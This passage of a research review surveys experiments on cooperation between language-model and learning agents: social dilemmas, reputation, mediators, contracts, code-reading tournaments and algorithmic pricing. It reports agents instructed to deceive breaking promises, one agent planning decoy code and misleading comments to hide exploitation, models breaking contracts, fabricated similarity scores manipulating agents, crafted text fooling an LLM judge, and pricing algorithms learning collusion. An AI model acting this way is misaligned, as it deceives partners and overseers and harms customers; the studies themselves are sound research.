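Counting broken announcements is a poor way to measure harm, because they didn't always hurt the other players. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each is tempted to order the expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and earned 2 points each, while the Llama agents announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and earned almost 3.

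In mixed groups, the problem was instead that some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as non-binding. This produced gaps in payoffs that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Two firms could have the same problem the first time their agents meet, even if each firm's agents work well with one another.

Honest messages can help agents recover from mistakes. In Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, copies of the small open model Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a 10% chance that each move would flip. Without messages, agents with neutral instructions retaliated strictly, and in one game their moves stopped matching and they ended up defecting permanently. With messages, they could explain a defection and say what they would do next, and their chance of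 cooperating after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%.

Agents instructed to deceive used the same channel to promise cooperation, and broke 84% of those promises. This didn't help them much in the two-player game, because partners stopped cooperating. In a four-player game, some agents had to maintain a resource that everyone shared, so the others couldn't withhold its benefit from a liar. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 points per round without messages and 7.1 with them, while the benevolent agents' earnings fell from 2.1 to 1.4.

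### Cooperation that doesn't adapt

A model may cooperate because it has calculated that cooperating is to its advantage, or it may cooperate whatever the incentives are. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game designed to distinguish these cases. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

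If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does better on average by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2, and by contributing exactly the target when p is above 1/2. When p is zero, contributing only lowers a player's payoff.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when there was no risk. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which plan would earn more at a given risk, but then went on contributing the same amount as before.

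The original prompt described the pool as a climate account and said that the group must reach the target, so the models might have been following a moral cue. Neutral wording made little difference, and neither did removing two hints that suggested an equal split. When the prompt said that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Under that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

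The models also responded poorly to their partners. In some games, the other five players were simple programs that never contributed, so the model couldn't reach the target even by contributing all 40 of its units. The sensible choice was to keep everything, but no model did. These were mostly inexpensive models, and at least two ran without reasoning, so stronger models might adapt better.

Some evidence suggests that language models can follow changes in a partner's behaviour. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, the models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against 240 classic strategies and did about as well as the best of them. When an opponent switched strategy partway through a game, the models reacted within a few rounds. But the Prisoner's Dilemma is much more familiar than the collective-risk game, and a model can react to a switch just by copying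 its partner's recent moves. In the collective-risk game, working out that a contribution can't affect the result requires a calculation about the whole game.

Fixed habits of cooperation become a disadvantage when agents compete. Within a group in the collective-risk game, the player who contributes least earns most, unless a catastrophe is certain. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied higher earners, the model that contributed least took over the population, and the group failed more often. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its equal share did best at moderate and high risk, because groups with more such agents reached the target more often.

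## Experiments comparing repetition with reputation, mediators and contracts

Most experiments with language models vary the model or the prompt, and repetition is the only incentive to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues built a benchmark, CoopEval, to compare repetition with reputation, mediators and contracts. They kept the games and models the same and changed only which of these mechanisms they added to the rules.

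### How each mechanism works

The two firms whose agents test each other's software can illustrate all four, with the same payoffs as before.

Under repetition, an agent that skimps today can expect the same partner to skimp tomorrow.

Under reputation, each agent gets a new partner every round but can look up how that partner treated others. An agent that skimps on a job for one firm may therefore lose the cooperation of the next. But it is hard to tell cheats from agents that punish cheats. Suppose B's record shows that it skimped on a job for C. If C had earlier cheated an honest partner, B was punishing C, and A should still cooperate with B. A needs C's earlier record as well as B's to know this.

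A mediator is a third party that chooses an action for any player who delegates the choice to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. A good rule for the two firms is to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than acting alone.

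A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose both firms sign a contract under which any agent that skimps pays the other 3. Skimping when the partner is thorough now yields 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 5, and being thorough when the partner skimps yields 0 + 3 = 3 instead of 0. Each agent therefore does better by being thorough whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other's action.

### One theorem for all four

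Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. For any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs. Mutual cooperation is such an outcome, since both firms prefer it to mutual defection. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough δ. The folk theorem covers a wider range of payoffs for repetition, but this result applies to all four mechanisms.

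The proofs use the same idea as grim trigger, where players follow an agreed plan and anyone who departs from it faces the worse equilibrium. In a repeated game, the other players carry out this punishment themselves. With reputation, every player starts out "good" and becomes "bad" by failing to cooperate with a good partner. Players stay good by cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones. A mediator's rule includes the punishment, and a contract replaces it with a payment large enough to outweigh any gain from defecting.

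As usual, bad equilibria survive, including one in which everyone defects throughout and refuses to sign any contract.

The guarantee is also weaker for some of the versions Tewolde and colleagues tested. Their proof for reputation requires complete records, including those of earlier partners, but the models saw only the last three rounds. For shortened records, and for records that leave out earlier partners' histories, they proved only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on punishments that players would rather not carry out.

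### The experiment

The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash entered twice, with and without reasoning. They played four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma paid 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, with 3 and 0 when only one player defected.
- In a three-player public goods game, each contribution grew by half and the players split it equally, so contributors got back only half of what they put in.
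- In a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers chose among four prices and gained by undercutting each other.
- In the Trust Game, one player decided whether to invest more money with the other, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

The prompts told the models to maximise their own points and used neutral names for the actions. For repetition and reputation, the prompts also gave an 80% chance of another round. With this chance as the discount factor δ, a player who defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point immediately but loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points, from even three rounds of punishment. To reduce the role of luck, the software always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight.

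For mediation and contracts, every model first proposed a design. The players then voted for all the designs they approved of, and the most popular one took effect. A contract took effect only if every player also signed it. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

### Unequal results

In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for individual games are the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, rescaled. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of the six entrants.

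| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
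| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts had the highest average score, but the ranking varied by game. Repetition did nearly as well as mediation and contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it did best in the Trust Game. It fell behind in the other two games, which have more complicated choices or more players. With only four games, the gap between repetition and mediation is too small to show which is better in general. The evidence that reputation does worse than repetition is stronger, because both versions of reputation scored below repetition in every game.

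The average scores also don't show which models gained. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, which was possible because contracts can transfer points between players. Claude scored only 0.557. In the public goods game with contracts, it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player would have had if nobody had contributed, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

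Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperated reliably with each other earned more and spread. GPT-4o would have scored only 0.251 against the final populations under mediation, where the average score was 1.000. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run this test for reputation, because its scores come from changing groups of partners rather than fixed match-ups.

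These results show that selfish pressure can favour cooperation under the right rules. But part of the improvement came from models that used the mechanisms badly dying out. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, three of the six entrants died out. On a platform open to everyone, such models may not die out, and new agents may keep arriving. The simulation also included no agent trained to exploit the others, a case that Tewolde lists as ongoing work.

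### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

By the theorem, a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the models still have to find it, and some mechanisms make this easier. Once a good contract is in force, cooperation is the best choice whatever the others do. A good mediator comes close to this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no mediator can do so in the Traveler's Dilemma or the Trust Game. With repetition and reputation, cooperation is worthwhile only if others will respond to it, so a model has to predict their strategies. Tewolde suggests a similar explanation, which he calls strategic legibility, meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision.

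The voting procedure also helped, because the group needs only one good design. A model can easily propose a bad mediator, such as one that cooperates even when only one player delegates to it, leaving that player open to exploitation. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. Cooperation was at least as good as any other choice under 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game and 81% of those for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, every model except Claude succeeded in only 50–67% of its proposals.

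Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a good mediator. In some cases GPT-4o worked out that delegating was the best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". The two mechanisms did equally well after selection because it removed the weaker models.

Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Against partners that had just defected, they defected 80–100% of the time. In the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected or undercut 50–100% of the time. A few early defections could then reduce cooperation in many later encounters, because each new partner saw them.

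The version that included records of earlier partners scored lower than the simpler one, even though a player needs those records to recognise a justified punishment. The prompt presented them as a tree of matches within matches, which may have been hard to follow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simpler version's score fell from 0.54 at a δ of 0.7 to 0.32 at 0.9, whereas theory predicts that it should rise with δ. The fuller version showed no steady trend. With three runs per setting, some of this may be noise.

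Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written explanations into 15 types of justification. Self-interest and equilibrium play were the most common under every mechanism, so the models that cooperated mostly justified cooperation as profitable. Under reputation, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. Explanations occasionally cited reciprocity under repetition but not under reputation, even though the cooperative equilibrium under reputation depends on reciprocity.

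### How far the ranking extends

Tewolde and colleagues tested two versions of reputation and one version of every other mechanism, and other versions might do much better. Each model had to interpret the reputation records alone, with no shared rule about which defections were justified. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language models instead pass on free-form gossip about each other. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read one another's messages before they act. Reputation may therefore have scored low in CoopEval because it was presented poorly.

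The high scores for contracts depend on automatic payment. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested agreements that the parties could break. A customer and a caterer negotiated a supply contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. Language models broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of episodes, and making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't stop them. Direct instructions or institutional incentives to comply cut the rate to 2.8–13.1%, but the models earned considerably less.

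Automatic enforcement can work in richer settings than a payoff table. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models crossed a board on which each square cost a coloured chip, and some players needed chips that only their partner had. The players could agree in advance to pay for each other's moves, and either a program or a separate language model enforced the deal. These contracts improved cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Repetition needs no enforcer, so a platform designer's choice between contracts and repetition depends partly on whether anyone can enforce a contract.

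CoopEval's games are also small, with two to four actions per player and payoffs that fit in a table. The results may depend on the instruction to maximise points. A similar instruction made three of Pal and colleagues' models almost always defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the models in CoopEval reached 0.77 in that game.

### Telling models how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* extends the comparison to similarity scores. Nine models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with CoopEval's payoffs. The prompt included a figure, such as 70%, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own. If we treat this figure as the chance that the other agent would change its plan in the same way, as in the paper's model described earlier, cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting when the figure is above 50%.

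Six of the nine models roughly followed this logic. They defected at 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Even at 100%, it reasoned that two identical agents would both see that defection dominates. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o randomised at every score.

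The prompt's wording again affected cooperation. When the prompt described the same scores as percentages of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude always defected.

A similarity score is useful only if it predicts how the other agent will play. To test whether models checked this, the researchers told five of them where the score supposedly came from. Some prompts named a relevant test, such as questions about decision theory, and others named a career-interest test with items such as driving a bus. As a control, some prompts said that an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent and the score was the share of results that matched. The prompts also told the models to think hard about how much the test mattered.

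The source of the similarity score made little difference among the real tests. Of the four models that responded to similarity, DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored scores based on coins and dice, though they sometimes cooperated when the match was 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to these random scores much as they did to meaningful ones, so a number that carried no information could lead them to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the source. The paper warns that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents. A defector who used one to get an agent to cooperate would get 3 and leave that agent with 0.

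The researchers then gave the models real similarity scores, some based on how often two models gave the same answers on a test. With scores from personality or moral questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they achieved less than 2%, because their answers rarely matched. When models instead judged their similarity from the other model's answers and explanations on that exam, they rated it much higher and achieved 62%. Models that overestimate their similarity may therefore cooperate more, but with less justification.

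The paper ranks the 72% result second among the tested mechanisms, just above mediation, but this ranking compares results from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracts 0.84, so the measured similarity scores did worse than all three. The best result from models' own judgements, 0.80, is between repetition and mediation.

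## Experiments in which strategies are written as code or text

A similarity score reduces another agent to a single number. People were already exchanging whole programs years before language models could read them.

### Two tournaments on LessWrong

In 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, entered programs in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. It played every other entry once but never a copy of itself, and entrants could not copy one another's code, so a CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, would never have cooperated.

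The organiser, AlexMennen, announced the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013). The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random, and the winner favoured defection. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) cites this result as evidence that attempts to analyse code failed thoroughly.

That reading is only partly right, because the ranking came from one run and luck mattered a great deal. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, but their averages were within 0.1 of each other when a reader reran the tournament 100 times. The original winner fell to third place in the reruns, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh.

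The new leaders were the programs of two entrants called Quinn and selbram. Both programs examined their opponents, but Quinn's cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators, and selbram's defected against everyone. So the tournament is weak evidence that ignoring code is a good strategy, and better evidence that reading code rarely led to cooperation.

Quinn explained in the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that the program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and lose a point. The delay earned Quinn nothing directly, but only the top-ranked entrant won a prize, which gave entrants a motive to lower each other's scores that players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma don't have.

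Other entrants had trouble making their programs work. One program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code. The last-placed entry searched its opponent's text for words such as "quine", "eval" and "thread". It would have cooperated with a program that always defects, since that program contained none of these words. Simulation didn't help much against the random programs, because one simulated move is poor evidence of what a random program will do next.

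A different organiser ran a successor tournament in 2014, under rules set out in *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*. Matches lasted exactly 100 rounds. Programs couldn't read their opponents' code, but they could run it from any starting history and observe the result. The organiser conceded that this was "not really 'program equilibrium'". Eleven programs competed, and the lower-scoring half dropped out after each set of matches until one program won or the survivors tied.

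The organiser repeated the whole contest 1,000 times. In 963 of the repeats, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other in every round. All three simulated the opponent to check whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

Simulation also weakens the argument that a known last round destroys cooperation. A program can simulate its opponent's final move and punish a defection before it happens. Under the running payoffs, which this tournament also used, an opponent gains 2 points by defecting in round 100. But if the program predicts this and defects from round 98, the opponent gets at most 3 points in the last three rounds instead of 9. This defence didn't always work. In 32 of the repeats, a program called TatForTit won by defecting near the end of its matches.

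### Can language models read a strategy?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built a test called SPARC to find out whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code, which most of the 2013 entries could not do. The test contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written in Python by people and averaging 76 lines each. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to get the right answer.

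A model might infer the answer from a strategy's name, so in the masked version of the test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed all comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of functions and variables with meaningless strings. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The first two models are reasoning models, and the others were told to think step by step.

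| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The better models lost little accuracy without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy a lot. Mistral Small scored 40.2% on the original code when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned first. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

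The scores are less impressive than they look, since always giving the more common answer would get at least half the questions right. The question also doesn't test whether a model can predict how a strategy responds to defection, which a player needs to know. Tit for tat and CooperateBot both cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperator, so the right answer is "yes" for both, but a player can safely exploit only CooperateBot. The scores also don't show how well models would understand strategies written to mislead them, since none of these were.

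### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents write programs for each other to read. Both agents in a pair used Kimi K2, an open-weight model. In each of ten exchanges, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words and turned it into Python. The two programs, each with access to the other's current code, then played ten rounds. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

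The agents differed only in their instructions. Payoff-seeking agents were told to maximise their score. Cooperative agents were told to maximise their score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped, and were reminded that the opponent would later see their code.

In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, all three types of agent generally did best when paired with cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited moderately. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. In GPT-4o's evaluations, deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones that often used feints, while cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program.

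One deceptive agent in the Coin Game worked out from its opponent's code that the opponent always chose coins by the same simple rule. The agent planned to predict the opponent's next step and pick the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function and a comment calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program did look one step ahead, but it contained neither the decoy nor the comment.

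That program also never read its opponent's current code. It contained a version of the rule from the opponent's previous program, so it would have made wrong predictions if the opponent had changed its approach. This was typical, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found when they measured how much each program used its opponent's code while running. The amount fell sharply after the first exchange. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler, as agents settled on variants of tit for tat that relied on the history of moves.

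### Reciprocity or program equilibrium?

Programs can be in program equilibrium without reading each other's code. As Duclaux and colleagues note, any equilibrium of the original game becomes a program equilibrium if the players submit programs that carry it out regardless of the code they receive. The original game here was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and the prompt stated the length. Its only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

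Two programs that ignore each other's code and cooperate are therefore not in program equilibrium. A pair of tit-for-tat programs earn 30 points each, but a player who switches to a program that defects in the tenth and last round earns 32. A program could prevent this by checking its opponent's code for a last-round defection, but programs that have stopped reading code can't do this. They cooperate through ordinary reciprocity, much like the models that chose their own moves and cooperated to the end of games of known length.

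Transparency still mattered between exchanges. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first exchange as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. An agent that found a planned betrayal in the opponent's old code could respond in its next program, even if the betrayal had never been carried out. In this respect the experiment resembles a repeated game between the agents writing the programs, in which each agent sees the other's whole strategy after every round as well as the moves it led to.

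Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria, based on a simulation of selection among the three types. They calculated how much each type earned against every other and applied replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, payoff-seeking agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture.

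Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to program, whereas a reciprocal strategy for the Coin Game must track positions and coins. This is plausible, but the simulation compares only three types of agent, all the same model with different instructions. A population counts as stable if neither of the other two types would earn more by entering it. A different kind of program might still do better, as the last-round defector does against tit for tat.

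In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs even if the text didn't match exactly. Pairs of these programs played 20 rounds and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the same model wrote both programs from the same prompt, which suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so some of this cooperation may have had nothing to do with similarity. The prompt also suggested counting how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code, a check that an opponent could fool as easily as the 2013 keyword search.

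### Improving a program against a known partner

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to search for the best reply to a partner's program. A language model can read a program, which avoids the difficulty of feeding one neural network into another. Two agents take turns, and on each turn OpenAI's o4-mini reads the partner's code, writes a program, and revises it using error messages and the results of test games. The procedure keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined reward.

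Lin and colleagues tested this on tasks in which both agents want the same result. In the Climbing Game, one agent picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

An agent that knows nothing about its partner will avoid the first two rows, because it could lose 30 in either. Knowing the partner's choice removes that risk but may not lead to the best cell. The best reply to row 3 is column 2, and the best reply to column 2 is row 2, where the agents get stuck at 7. Lin and colleagues' agents reached 11 immediately. Most likely, the model saw the table and chose the largest number, in which case reading the partner's code contributed little.

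The agents also found the best outcome in two other small games, but did much worse in Level-Based Foraging, where two agents move around a grid and must collect each piece of food together. Some individual games came close to the best known score, but average performance was unstable and fell in the later stages. Some programs didn't run.

The method would probably not produce cooperation in a social dilemma. The language model reads the partner's code while writing its program, but the finished program doesn't. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to any program that doesn't read its opponent's code is to defect. In a ten-round game, a series of best replies would replace cooperation with defection, starting in the last round and working back to the first. Keeping the pair of programs with the highest combined reward might preserve an earlier, cooperative pair, but either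 agent could then gain by changing its program. Lin and colleagues say that open exchange of code makes sense in fully cooperative tasks because nobody has a reason to deceive.

### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaces code with descriptions of strategies. An entrant with access to a language model could submit a program that has the model summarise the opponent's code and then acts on the summary. Glass argues that the program's action would then depend only on the summary, so players might as well submit descriptions of their strategies.

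In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. Every pair of players meets twice, once in each role. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies for this recipient.

Glass assumes diminishing returns, so that receiving v units is worth ln(1 + v). Over the two meetings, each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, the sharer gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. This is a mild Prisoner's Dilemma, because sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. It is a dilemma only because of the diminishing returns. If every unit were worth the same, two players who shared would each receive 60 over the two meetings, the same as if both had taken.

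Nine strategies, about 500 words in all, played each other and copies of themselves, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

| Strategy | Shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | recipients that would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators that don't also reward defectors | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | recipients that would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | recipients that follow reciprocal norms | 56.30 |
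| Anti-exploiter | recipients that seem kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | recipients whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | recipients whose choices depend on whom they face | 52.86 |
| Generous | everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | no one | 40.43 |

Conditional strategies took the first seven places. For each of the bottom six, some other strategy in the pool did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

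Agents with good intentions can fail to cooperate because they disagree about how to treat a third party. For example, the strategies Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with cooperators and punish defectors, but they take from each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards defectors, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. In a model of strong selection, about 80% of random starting populations ended with the coalition's norm and the rest with Chivalry's. The surviving strategies shared with one another in both cases, so the two outcomes were almost equally good.

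### Judgement instead of proof

GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as the original judge in 79 of the 81 cases (97.5%), and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78 (96.3%). All the disagreements were about finer distinctions, such as whether a strategy was generous enough to defectors for the coalition to punish it. The broad ranking is therefore fairly secure, but the order at the top isn't, because Mirror won by 0.05 points and a single changed decision moves a dictator's score by 0.68. In eight cases involving Chivalry, Fable 5's cybersecurity filter wrongly flagged the text as dangerous, and an older model decided instead.

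When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each shares if the other would. This rule is satisfied whether both share or both take, and logic alone doesn't determine which will happen. FairBot avoids the problem through Löb's theorem, and ε-grounded FairBot avoids it by having a small chance of cooperating without looking at the other program. Here the judge chose sharing, reasoning that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat are cooperative in spirit. Glass defends this as what the author of such a strategy would want. That may be so, but cooperation then depends partly on the judge's tendencies, and a judge trained differently might choose taking. Chivalry avoids the circularity because it depends only on how the recipient would treat someone who always shares.

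The judge also carries out whatever the text implies, so a player can't publish one strategy and follow another. Agents from two different firms would have no such guarantee unless a platform ran them from their published strategies.

Even with that guarantee, readers make mistakes. Suppose that, under the running payoffs, a partner cooperates with any strategy it reads as cooperative. It misreads cooperative strategies with probability m and hostile ones with probability h. A player who submits a cooperative strategy earns 3(1 − m) on average, and one who always defects earns 5h + (1 − h) = 1 + 4h. Cooperating is at least as good when

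3(1 − m) ≥ 1 + 4h.

If both kinds of error are equally common, cooperation survives error rates up to 2/7, or about 29%. The best model in SPARC was wrong about 12% of the time on masked code, and Glass's judges disagreed much less often than that. If m is 12%, a hostile strategy has to fool the reader more than 41% of the time for defection to score higher than cooperation.

That limit is reassuring only if errors are random. An attacker with access to the same language model could privately test many wordings and submit one that the model reliably misreads, which would bring h close to 1. Glass's tournament banned secret handshakes, and none of the nine rules involves misleading the judge, so high agreement between judges is poor evidence of how they would handle text written to mislead them. FairBot has the opposite weakness. It requires a proof, which keeps h at 0 but can make m high.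 When m is above 2/3, defecting gives a higher payoff even against FairBot.

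## Observations of algorithms and agents in markets

Competing sellers who keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, but high prices alone don't show that the sellers are reciprocating. Sellers may keep prices high because they expect a rival to punish a price cut, but two agents that run on the same model might also settle on the same high price because they had the same training. Shops that buy software from one supplier might charge similar prices because the supplier pools their data, and some software is bad at finding the most profitable price. A researcher can test these explanations by forcing one seller to cut its price, replacing its rival or hiding the rival's prices, which is easy in a simulation but hard in a real market.

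### Simulated markets with learning algorithms

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simulated sellers repeatedly set prices for similar products. Both used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit Q(s, a) from charging price a in situation s. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round, the seller replaced its old estimate with

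(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the possible next prices a′. The learning rate α sets how fast estimates change. The discount factor δ, here 0.95, plays the same role as the continuation probability. With 15 possible prices, each seller had 225 situations and 3,375 estimates to learn. The sellers chose prices at random to begin with, and did so less and less often.

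To see the dilemma in this market, suppose there are 100 potential customers per round and each unit costs 1 to make. At the competitive price of 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each seller earns about 22. At the monopoly price of 1.92, which a single owner of both firms would choose, each earns about 34. But if one seller charges 1.92, the other can earn about 41 by charging 1.66, leaving the first with about 20.

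Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Across a wide range of learning settings, the average was between 70% and 90%. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

This is surprising because these were independent learners, which usually end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the learning rule. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its policy in small steps, moved towards the competitive price in markets of this kind.

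The evidence that Q-learners reciprocate is strong. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both sellers then charged even less than the cut price, which would be unexpected if prices were just drifting back to their old level.

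High prices also mostly disappeared when punishment couldn't work. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and the coarse list of allowed prices could account for about 12% by itself. The gain was also small when the sellers had no memory of past prices. An earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found high prices even among short-sighted algorithms without memory, which suggests that those algorithms failed to learn the best strategy.

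The sellers' shared algorithm doesn't explain the result either. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners that used the same algorithm, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. Each seller had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The new pairs then recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

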